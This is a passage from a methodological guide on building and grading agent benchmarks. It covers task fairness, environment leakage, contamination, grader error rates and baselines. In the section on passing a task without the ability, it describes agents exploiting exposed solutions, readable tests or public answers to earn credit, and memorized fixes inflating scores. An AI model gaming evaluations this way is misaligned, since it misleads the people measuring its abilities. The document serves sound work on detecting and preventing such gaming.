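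After more than a year of reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) finds in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that most people write task instructions as they would write prompts, which are meant to help the agent succeed rather than test whether it can. The ExpertCrowd instructions, by contrast, state what the requester wants and never how to do it. They have a median length of 148 words, for changes with a median of 471 lines. A task can leave out the method and still be fair. It can also require the agent to learn a project's unwritten conventions by reading its code, but it is unfair if it depends on a fact that appears nowhere in the repository.

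OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many unfair tasks of this sort. It covered 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one implementation. One task, for example, is to show Python type hints in diagrams, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which is not in the description. A fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but its description covers only one.

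Comparing models will not reveal these faults if they affect every model equally. Finding them requires reading the failed attempts alongside the instruction. Shahidi and colleagues had three engineers check 58 grades on 30 of their tasks. The engineers considered five grades wrong. In all five cases, the attempt had been failed for lacking details that the description omitted.

### The environment and the reference solution

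Most coding benchmarks supply the environment as a *container image*, a package that holds the repository, programming tools and other software a task needs. The builder must decide what the agent can reach from inside the container and how much of the outside world to include.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires environment builders to clear all traces of earlier tasks, keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the set-up at release. KernelBench broke the second requirement by leaving correct results in GPU memory, where the agent's code could read them. A repository's version history is equally likely to leak the answer, because it may contain the later commit that fixed the bug. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore make later history unreadable, disconnect the environment from the network, and store the solution and hidden tests in a directory that the agent's user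 account cannot open.

If a task needs an outside service, the builder can use the real one or a local copy. The real service may change, fail or limit requests, so Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting interruptions and stopping the evaluation when they occur. A local copy stays the same but slowly becomes outdated. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) treats this trade-off as one of the main engineering problems of agent benchmarks.

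Researchers typically notice an unstable environment when two laboratories get different results with the same configuration. The laboratories could check that they used the same environment image by comparing a fixed identifier calculated from its contents. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, looked for such identifiers in eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks and found that none fully disclosed one. Ghaderi scored the papers alone in a single pass, so a second reader might score borderline cases differently.

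The *reference solution* is one that the builder knows to be correct. If it passes in the finished environment, the task is possible. If it fails, something is wrong with the environment, the tests or the solution. Vrdoljak and colleagues automated this check: a task image cannot be built unless its reference solution earns full marks and the unchanged repository earns none. Untested reference solutions were the most common recorded reason for rejecting submitted tasks. A reference solution can also go out of date after release. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the slides for a talk on the checklist, reports that this happened in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use.

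### Passing a task without the ability

Even a solvable task with correct tests can measure the wrong thing. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, explain this by describing a benchmark as a protocol with four parts:

P = {E, I, S, V}

E is the environment and I is the flow of information. Together they determine what the agent can see and change. S is the scoring function, which assigns credit, and V is the verification mechanism, which provides evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way. In the example study, S is the rule that a repair must pass the tests, and V might be a search of each trajectory for signs that the agent found the published repair. Many benchmarks have an S but hardly any V. Shao and colleagues say that a score has *protocol validity* only if an agent cannot succeed under the protocol without the intended ability.

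The simplest way for a task to fail is for its answer to be public. One task in a benchmark called AutoLab asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best network known, which has 60 comparisons, is public. An agent wrote it down with no recorded search and received full marks.

An environment can also expose state that should be hidden, for example by letting the agent read the tests or edit the file that stores the score. Tasks generated by a program can be too predictable. Suppose a script plants bugs by always changing "<" to "<=". An agent that has noticed the pattern can search for "<=" and ignore the bug report. An agent allowed to submit many times can also work out a hidden target from the scores.

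A shortcut distorts the result only if an agent uses it and receives credit for doing so. Shao and colleagues call these steps expose, exploit and mislead, and measure the distortion as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If an agent scores 0.9 with the solution file in reach and 0.3 after the researcher removes it (again invented), G is 0.6. In their audit of 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks, a language model judged each suspicious event, and its findings counted only if they matched the trajectory, the submission and the grade. The audit found exposure and exploitation in 67.0% of the trajectories from one science benchmark and in 66.7% of AutoLab's tasks. Where a comparison was possible, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Those two benchmarks are the paper's most prominent cases, and a comparison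 requires a known shortcut, so the figures show how bad the problem can get more than how common it is.

Whether something is a shortcut depends on the study's claim. A company that wants bugs fixed by any legal means may be happy for its agent to use a published repair, but the example study's claim rules this out. Cutting off the network, as Liu and Han did, stops the agent from looking up published repairs during the run, but it doesn't remove those the model learned in training.

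### Contamination

OpenAI first noticed contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the release of the Django web framework that introduced this parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit memorized details. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given part of one sentence, GPT-5.2 reconstructed the condition and early return from the original fix to Django's login code.

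These tests prove that a model has seen the solutions, but they don't measure how many points that adds to its score. The effect is probably largest on tasks whose own tests are faulty. On a sound task, remembering the solution gives a capable model a head start. But if a test requires a function name that the task description never mentions, even a capable model may pass only if it remembers the name.

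One of several defences is to use *dated tasks*, which were created after a model's training data ends, so the model cannot have learned their solutions. Newer models have later training data, so the builder must keep collecting tasks, and scores from different years then refer to different tasks. The builder also needs to know when each model's training data ends.

*Private subsets* keep some tasks secret. Vrdoljak and colleagues published 24 of their 100 tasks and held back 76. Outsiders can't check the hidden tasks for faults and have to trust that they resemble the public ones. The hidden tasks also aren't fully secret, because testing a commercial model means sending the instructions and relevant code to its provider. Drawing tasks from private code, as Shahidi and colleagues do, has the same limits. It suits a company choosing a tool for itself better than researchers who want others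 to repeat their work.

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that the builder of a benchmark puts in every file, so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. OpenAI recommends strict use of canary strings and password protection. The strings work only if every developer filters for them, and filtering misses copies or summaries that lack the string. They would have done little to keep SWE-bench Verified's solutions out of training data, because the solutions also appear in the original repositories and release notes, which had no canary string.

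*Original tasks* avoid this last problem because no public solution exists when the builder writes them. After publication, they are as exposed as any other tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared each of their tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets. This check can catch accidental overlap with those datasets, but not a similar repair in ordinary code.

None of these measures improves the tests. OpenAI found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended as a replacement in February 2026, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But the tasks had faults much like those of the older set.

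### Piloting and the choice of difficulty

A pilot is a small trial with real agents before release. Zhu and colleagues advise looking for odd patterns. If agents fail tasks that should be easy, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, the hard ones may have a shortcut. ExpertCrowd ran each task five times with Claude Opus 5 and required an investigation of any task the model never solved, since a broken grader can also cause five failures. The builder repairs or removes the faulty tasks and repeats the pilot, because a repair can introduce new faults.

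Pilots also show how difficult the tasks are, and researchers disagree about how to use this information. Steunebrink argues that tasks should have practical value for industry, be written by domain experts, fall within a "frontier difficulty band", and produce diagnostic results as well as an average. The band is meant to exclude tasks that every system passes or fails, since these do not help to rank the systems. Shahidi and colleagues similarly require every model's pass rate on a new benchmark to lie between 10% and 85%. Steunebrink works for Toptal's ExpertCrowd, which supplies expert authors, and so has a commercial interest in recommending them, but OpenAI made a similar recommendation after its own audits.

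It is hard to write tasks whose pass rate falls within a chosen range. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), five leading models wrote tasks that a target model was supposed to pass 12.5% to 75% of the time, but only 15% to 25% of the tasks had pass rates in that range. Builders therefore tend to write many candidate tasks, measure their difficulty and keep those in the range, which creates other problems.

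The hardest tasks in a benchmark include the broken ones. Harbor, a project that converts agent benchmarks to a common format, selected 82 difficult tasks from 6,627 candidates. Its team found that the main challenge was telling difficult tasks from broken ones, since a task that no leading agent solves often has a faulty instruction or test. The 59.4% fault rate in SWE-bench Verified comes from an OpenAI audit that covered only tasks o3 often failed, so the rate in the rest of the benchmark could be much lower.

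Selecting tasks that one system fails can also bias the comparison. Suppose that the single agent and the team in the example study each reliably solve 120 of 200 candidate tasks, and that the tasks one solves are independent of the tasks the other solves (the numbers are invented). The single agent fails 80 tasks, and the team solves 60% of these, or 48. A researcher who keeps only those 80 tasks will report 0% for the single agent and 60% for the team, even though the two are equally good. Real systems that share a model fail many of the same tasks, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

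*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, shows how severe selection can be. Of the about 400 tasks that passed its automated checks, only 26 were good enough to keep. Reviewers rejected a task if a leading agent's average performance over three attempts was at least two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the best achievable. The builders acknowledge that their results apply to this selected set and not to typical engineering work. They measured difficulty with four models to limit bias against any one of them, but all four came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the selection may still favour models from other companies.

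A partial safeguard is to test the finished benchmark on systems that played no part in building it. Shahidi and colleagues built theirs with Claude models. When two models scored too close together on the tasks for one group of developers, their system rewrote the query that selected tasks to favour larger changes, which replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. This selection could by itself have produced the ranking the builders expected, so they froze the rules, drew new tasks and tested two OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, the order they had predicted. This supports using the benchmarks to rank models, but the pass rates do not estimate success on the engineers' everyday work.

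A difficulty band therefore suits a public leaderboard, which is meant to separate the best systems. Even there, harder tasks may not be the best way to restore separation, since Dong and colleagues trace much of its loss to pass/fail grading. The band does not suit the example study, whose threshold of 5 percentage points is based on the costs and benefits of ordinary bug reports. The study's tasks should be a random sample of such reports. The researcher should remove only tasks with a demonstrable fault, regardless of which systems passed them, and can report results for difficult bugs separately.

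### Publishing, maintaining and retiring

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) argues for openness because private methods, code and data are harder for others to examine or build on. But keeping tasks private helps protect against contamination. A reasonable compromise is to publish the construction rules, the environments and a random sample of the tasks, and keep the rest private. The sample needs to be random because outsiders cannot judge the hidden tasks from ones the builder picked by hand.

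A published benchmark needs maintenance because software dependencies disappear and users discover faults. Epoch AI, a research group that tests new models, bases its *SWE-bench Verified* results page on only the 484 of 500 tasks that it validated on its own infrastructure. Any correction changes what a score means, so each version needs its own number, and researchers need to rerun systems, or at least regrade their earlier runs, before comparing scores across versions.

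OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to correct the original SWE-bench. It had engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three to each task, and kept 500. Developers of leading models soon routinely reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI began the audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible. The audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks examined (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every task except these would score about 84%, so the leading agents had little room left for honest improvement. Dong and colleagues found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differed by less than the errors in the tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

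The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then checked these tasks too. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. Agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken, while a review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it in July 2026.

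A benchmark is due for retirement when its remaining failures come mostly from its own faults, or when the differences between systems are smaller than its errors. Faulty tasks may keep scores from ever reaching 100%, so waiting for that is a mistake. Faults can also change the answer to a research question while scores are still far below 100%. Suppose that 30% of the example study's 200 tasks rejected every repair, however good. The single agent's 120 successes and the team's 128 would then all come from the other 140 tasks. Their success rates on those tasks would be 86% and 91%, and the gap would grow from 4 points to 5.7, which is above the threshold at which the team is worth its cost.

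## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

In one full pass of the example study, the grader gives 400 verdicts, 200 for each system. It can wrongly pass a failed attempt (a *false pass*) or wrongly fail a successful one (a *false fail*). The team leads by only eight tasks, so a few errors in its favour could account for the whole lead.

### Kinds of grader

The usual grader for a bug repair is a *test suite*. SWE-bench, as OpenAI describes it, has two sets of tests for each task. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second passes before the repair and should still pass afterwards. The agent sees neither set. When the run ends, the grader applies the patch and passes the attempt only if every test passes. This is fast and cheap, but the tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong repair can pass if it behaves correctly on those. Tests can also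 fail correct repairs, as happened with the test that required the name `get_annotation`.

Graders that compare an answer with a key can be too strict in the same way. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, the key contained 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. According to Anthropic, its score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and tasks and a switch to a less restrictive harness, so the grader explains only part of the rise.

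For agents that operate websites or desktop software, the grader often inspects the *final state of the environment*. It may read a database record the agent should have changed, or open a file the agent should have saved. This method produces a false fail if the agent reaches an acceptable state the task's author did not foresee, and a false pass if the end state looks right but the agent broke a rule on the way, for instance by deleting and recreating a customer's account instead of editing it as asked.

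Some results, such as a research report or the tone of a support conversation, have no single correct state. A language model can grade these with a *rubric*, a list of criteria in plain words. The model receives the task, the agent's result and sometimes the trajectory, and gives a verdict on each criterion. A fixed rule then combines the verdicts. Anthropic advises grading each dimension in a separate call and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. Model judges can recognize solutions that nobody anticipated, but their verdicts may change from one call to the next, and they may give an agent credit for work it falsely claims to have done.

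*Human judgement* is the usual standard for checking the other graders, but it is slow and expensive, and people disagree. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research group METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches by agents and 47 by humans, without telling them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, perhaps partly because they reviewed them without their usual automated checks.

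Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, with models where code is not flexible enough, and with people mainly to check the other two. Combining two graders reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a test suite and a model judge each pass 10% of failed attempts and fail 5% of successful ones, and that their errors are independent. If an attempt must satisfy both, only 1% of failed attempts pass, but almost 10% of successful ones fail. If it needs to satisfy only one, 19% of failed attempts pass and 0.25% of successful ones fail. In practice, both graders tend to miss the same subtle faults, so requiring both removes fewer false passes than it would if their errors were independent.

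Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, combined tests with a model's judgement because their agents wrote whole programs from a list of requirements. The original programs' tests did not fit the new code, so a separate agent, which could not change the code under test, adapted them. A model then read the test results, the code and the requirements, and judged three times whether each requirement was implemented. A requirement counted as implemented only if all three judgements were positive. The repetition guards against random variation, but not against a mistake that the model makes every time.

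In the example study, success means only that the code works, so a test suite is the natural grader. A rubric for tidy code would measure something else, and the researcher should report its scores separately.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often graders wrongly report failure. The team sampled 158 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures, choosing them to cover different agents and applications. They used eight to refine the labelling instructions and analysed the other 150.

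GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled each trajectory independently from the recorded reasoning, actions and screenshots. The possible labels were genuine failure, grader error, broken task and unclear. Two groups of people then each reviewed all 74 trajectories on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. For these 104 trajectories, the final label was the one the two groups agreed on or, if they differed, the majority label among the two groups and two models. The other 46 trajectories kept the label the models had agreed on.

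Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these (10.7% of the sample), the agent had done the task and the verdict was a grader error. In the other 7 (4.7%), the task was broken and the agent could not have completed it.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
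| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Grading errors and broken tasks need different remedies. WebArena's graders rejected acceptable answers whose text did not match the key, and OSWorld's scripts missed valid alternative solutions. Researchers can correct such errors by regrading stored runs. AssistantBench's tasks use the live web, where dead search engines and CAPTCHAs stopped the agents. Those tasks need repair or removal, because regrading cannot recover the lost runs. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 cases, but that is too few to show that its graders are reliable.

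The 15.3% is uncertain because the labellers disagreed. On the 104 cases that all four labelled, the share of verdicts each considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Removing the screenshots also reduced the number of grader errors found, from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude. The audit did not examine any passes, so it gives no estimate of false passes.

It also does not give the *false-fail rate*, the share of successful attempts that the grader fails. Calculating this rate requires the total number of successes. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, provide that number for one model, GPT-5.5, on 165 web tasks in four settings. They reviewed every run the grader had failed and overturned a verdict only if the records showed the agent had met the requirements. The grader had missed 9 to 14 successes per setting, which lowered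 the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. If all its passes were right, its false-fail rate ranged from 15.5% to 24.6% across the settings.

These errors did not affect all settings equally. In one comparison, the agent's graded successes fell from 49 to 43 when its step limit was raised from 15 to 25. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57. An experimenter who trusted the grader might have concluded that allowing more steps made the agent worse.

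### False passes from weak tests

Most of the evidence on false passes comes from SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, all written by the top 30 agents, and then strengthened the tests in two stages. The first stage located the code that each repair affects and added tests for the lines that the old tests never ran. In the second, a model wrote *mutants*, here meaning plausible but wrong variants of the correct repair, and new tests to catch the mutants that still passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%.

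One task is to change how Django passes a password to a database program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so twenty-five patches passed it even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The second-placed agent lost only 12 points and moved to first. Weak tests had therefore favoured some agents over others. Models wrote the new tests, so some of the rejected patches may be correct, although Yu and colleagues included steps to loosen tests that rejected equivalent repairs.

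Other methods give different figures:

- *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 passing patches. Running all the developers' available tests exposed 68 of them (7.8%) as wrong. Tests that compare each patch's behaviour with that of the reference solution flagged 260, but when people examined 77 of these, they judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.
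- Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, wrote a formal specification for each task, a mathematical statement of what the code must do for every permitted input. About a quarter of the test-passing patches by Claude Opus 4.8 violated theirs.
- In the METR study, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches, even after an adjustment for the 68% baseline. Some of these rejections were for poor style, which is not a false pass if the claim is only about working code.

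The figures range from 8% to about half because both the definitions of a correct repair and the methods differ. The 51 uncertain cases show that agreement is hard to reach because the issue often does not specify what the program should do with an unusual input. Nobody can then say whether a patch that handles the input differently from the reference is wrong.

Stronger tests can also fail correct solutions if they require more than the task description does. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged such tests in 13% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that engineers expected to take under 15 minutes, and in 58% of those expected to take over an hour. This error is therefore likely to be largest in results reported separately for difficult bugs.

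### Validating a grader

The easiest way to check a grader is to give it *control submissions*, for which the researcher already knows the right verdict. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, but Zhu and colleagues found that it passed some of τ-bench's airline tasks. A known correct solution should pass. Developers often write the tests to fit the reference solution, so a correct solution written in a different way is a better check for false fails.

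Controls can also be nearly correct solutions. Ma and colleagues require their specifications to reject the unrepaired code and nearly all versions of the repair with a single operator changed. *EnvOS* (2026) applies the idea to run records by giving its scoring programs both valid records and records with known defects, such as a missing trajectory or a run by the wrong model. The programs should mark a defective record as an invalid run, not as a failure by the agent.

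Controls show whether a grader can make an obvious mistake, but not how often it errs on real attempts. To estimate that error rate, the researcher needs a *blind human-labelled sample*. It should contain passes and fails from every system under test. The labellers should not know the grader's verdict or which system made the attempt, and they should finish before anyone compares the labels.

*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, followed most of this procedure for a grader based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An independent annotator judged 872 rubric criteria without seeing the grader's verdicts or reasons, and the researchers froze these labels before comparing them:

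| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 683 | 30 | 713 |
| Grader: fail | 43 | 116 | 159 |
| Total | 726 | 146 | 872 |

The grader and the annotator agreed on 799 criteria, or 91.6%. This sounds better than it is, because a grader that passed everything would have agreed on 726 (83.3%). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

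Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the grader and the annotator had each given verdicts at random while keeping their own pass rates. The grader passed 81.8% of the criteria and the annotator 83.3%, so p_e is 0.818 × 0.833 + 0.182 × 0.167 = 0.711. Kappa is then (0.916 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) = 0.71. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

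The kappa a grader needs depends on its purpose. Agreement between people is a useful comparison, and it can be modest. In the computer-use audit, kappa between the two human groups was only 0.59, but the set deliberately included every case on which the models had disagreed.

Kappa also combines false passes, which raise a success rate, with false fails, which lower it, so the researcher should report each separately. *SearchAuditor* reports that the annotator rejected 30 of the grader's 713 passes (4.2%) and accepted 43 of its 159 fails (27.0%). Correcting a success rate requires different percentages, calculated from the attempts that truly failed or truly succeeded. The *false-pass rate* is the share of true failures that the grader passes, which here is 30/146, or 20.5%, even though only 4.2% of the grader's passes were wrong. The *false-fail rate* is the share of true successes that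 the grader fails, which is 43/726, or 5.9%.

The same conversion applies to SWE-bench. Suppose a fifth of the single agent's 120 passes in the example study are incorrect, and all 80 of its fails are correct. Then 104 attempts truly failed and the tests passed 24 of them, a false-pass rate of 23%.

When an attempt must meet every criterion, the grader's errors on individual criteria accumulate. In *SearchAuditor*, according to the annotator's labels, 14% of the cases the grader passed should have failed, and 21% of the cases it failed should have passed. The sample should therefore test the grader's final verdict as well as its judgment on each criterion.

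### Biases of language-model judges

Earlier research cited by Gan and colleagues found that model judges can favour an answer because of its position in a pair or because it came from the same model, and can give inconsistent verdicts. Position doesn't matter when the judge sees one attempt at a time, but the judge may still favour its own model's output, so using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution.

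More recently, *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions in conversation, found that a judge detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported no failures in the main batch of conversations. Models that audit benchmarks may be lenient too. When OpenAI examined SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agent-led review did so in 4.1%.

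The most serious bias when comparing systems is that a judge may be more accurate on one than on another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A simple measure of a judge's quality is J, its *true-pass rate* (the share of successful attempts that it passes) minus its false-pass rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On the biology questions, the two judges had a J of 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers, but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points better than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind.

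These were exam answers, not the work of agents, but there is a specific reason to expect the same problem with a team that includes a reviewer. The reviewer is a language model that sends patches back until they look right, so the wrong patches that remain are ones it accepted. A judge built on a similar model may accept them too, and could then have a higher false-pass rate for the team than for the single agent. Test suites can have the same problem, since the reviewer may also check that a patch handles the usual inputs, which weak tests are most likely to cover.

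### Correcting a success rate for grading error

If the error rates are known, a researcher can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. The grader's passes consist of successful attempts that it rightly passes and failed attempts that it wrongly passes:

observed = true-pass rate × true rate + false-pass rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

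Epidemiologists have used this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct disease rates for errors in a diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, but it works for any pass/fail grader.

Suppose the example study's grader has a true-pass rate of 95% and a false-pass rate of 10% for both systems (these figures are also invented). The single agent's 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 58.8%, and the team's 64% becomes 0.54/0.85 = 63.5%. The gap grows from 4 to 4.7 points because a grader with the same error rates for both systems multiplies the true difference by J, which is 0.85 here. The corrected gap is still below the 5 points at which the team pays for itself.

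Suppose the team's false-pass rate is 20%. Its true success rate is then (0.64 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 58.7%, and it no longer has an advantage. *SearchAuditor* argues that its grader's errors do not affect comparisons because the same grader judged every method. That holds only if the grader also has the same error rates for every method.

Researchers disagree about how far they can rely on this correction. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of successes differs between the labelled sample and the test data, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Under this assumption, researchers could save labelling by measuring the error rates once and reusing them for other systems. Fiedler tested such reuse on the biology answers and found that it made the estimates worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. With separate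 error rates for each model, the estimates no longer showed a clear difference in the wrong direction, but their intervals were too wide to be useful.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled success rate in a sample of one system's attempts and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's pass rates on that sample and on the remaining attempts. No formula fully makes up for a poor grader, though. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

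The error rates are estimates too, and their uncertainty belongs in the result. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With t for the true rate, o for the observed rate, T for the true-pass rate and F for the false-pass rate, it is

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)²·F(1 − F)/m_F + t²·T(1 − T)/m_T] / (T − F)²

where n is the number of graded attempts, and m_F and m_T are the numbers of truly failed and truly successful attempts in the labelled sample. For the single agent, with n = 200 and 100 labelled attempts of each kind, the 95% margin of error grows from 6.8 points before the correction to 9.0 points after it.

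Resampling the data is another way to get an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for 65,704 pairs of review comments that GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. The labelled sample had only 164 pairs, and the correction for GPT-5.4's errors assumes that its error rates on those pairs hold for all the others.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a true-pass rate above the false-pass rate, so the judge must do better than guessing. When the two rates are close, small errors in either produce large errors in the result. If a judge reports no failures, as in *Catching One in Five*, the true failure rate remains unknown until people check some of the attempts.

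Researchers who have people label attempts to correct a judge could instead use those labels to measure the success rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two uses of the same labels on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Direct measurement was more precise than correcting any of the seven judges they tried. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge did better.

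Strengthening the tests before the experiment is a better use of effort than checking many attempts by hand, although hand-checking is realistic in the example study, which has only 400 attempts. If the false-pass rates were 10% for one system and 20% for the other, even 80 labelled failures from each would leave a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference. The researcher could not confidently tell a real advantage for the team from one that the grader created. Stronger tests let fewer wrong patches pass for either system, which limits how much a difference in false-pass rates can distort the comparison.

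## Choosing baselines and deciding what to vary

The team in the example study solves 64% of its tasks. To credit teamwork for this result, the researcher has to show that a simpler system would have solved fewer. A *baseline* is a system run on the same tasks to rule out another explanation for a score. The single agent rules out the explanation that one agent with the same model and tools would do just as well, but it leaves other explanations open. For example, a short script that calls the model several times and keeps the best patch might also reach 64%.

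### What different baselines rule out

The *model without a harness* receives the task and answers once. If it does as well as the agent, the harness adds nothing. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), which studies agents that translate mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, uses this one-shot answer as its no-tools baseline. An agent can also do worse than its own model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents astronomy questions and access to a specialist astronomy model weaker than their own. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs. They averaged 68.5% correct, while their model alone scored 96.7%.

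For bug repair, a model without a harness can't see the repository, so someone would have to choose which files to show it. A *minimal harness*, which lets the model run commands and does little else, is a more practical baseline. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the minimal mini-SWE-agent with the full product OpenCode, using ten open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download). On 300 bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode led by about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model and by 2.67 with the strongest. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mini-SWE-agent nearly matched OpenCode, solving 33.7% of tasks compared with 34.3%. On ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs, only the latest models consistently benefited from OpenCode.

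A *repeated attempts* baseline helps rule out that a design wins only because it gets more tries. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, points out that an agent that picks the best of 40 mediocre patches may beat one that carefully refines a single patch. A benchmark score doesn't show which of these methods an agent used.

A comparison with a *tool without a language model*, such as a traditional program-repair tool, shows whether the task needs an LLM. Baltes and colleagues recommend looking for an approach of this kind that uses fewer resources and, even if the LLM performs better, discussing whether the improvement justifies the resources it used.

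Using the *strongest published system* as a baseline keeps a new method from looking good only because it was compared with a weak one. The system's published score is not enough, because the new experiment may use different data splits or grading code. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. They included a task only after reproducing the published headline score within a set tolerance. For three benchmarks, they had to add training code missing from the original release. Without this work, a set-up error could have lowered the starting score and made the agents' improvements look larger.

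### Retrying and the cost of accuracy

The case for cheap baselines owes much to Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*. They re-evaluated three prominent agent designs, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The designs debug failed code, search through alternative solutions or have the model reflect on its mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three much simpler strategies, all of which used the example tests supplied with each problem:

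- *Retry* calls the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests.
- *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Over five runs of each agent, warming was not significantly less accurate than the best of the elaborate designs. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. So nobody had shown that reflection or debugging was responsible for the high scores. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether such techniques help on harder tasks. HumanEval also suits retrying unusually well because the agent can use its example tests to decide when to stop, whereas a new bug report comes with no such tests.

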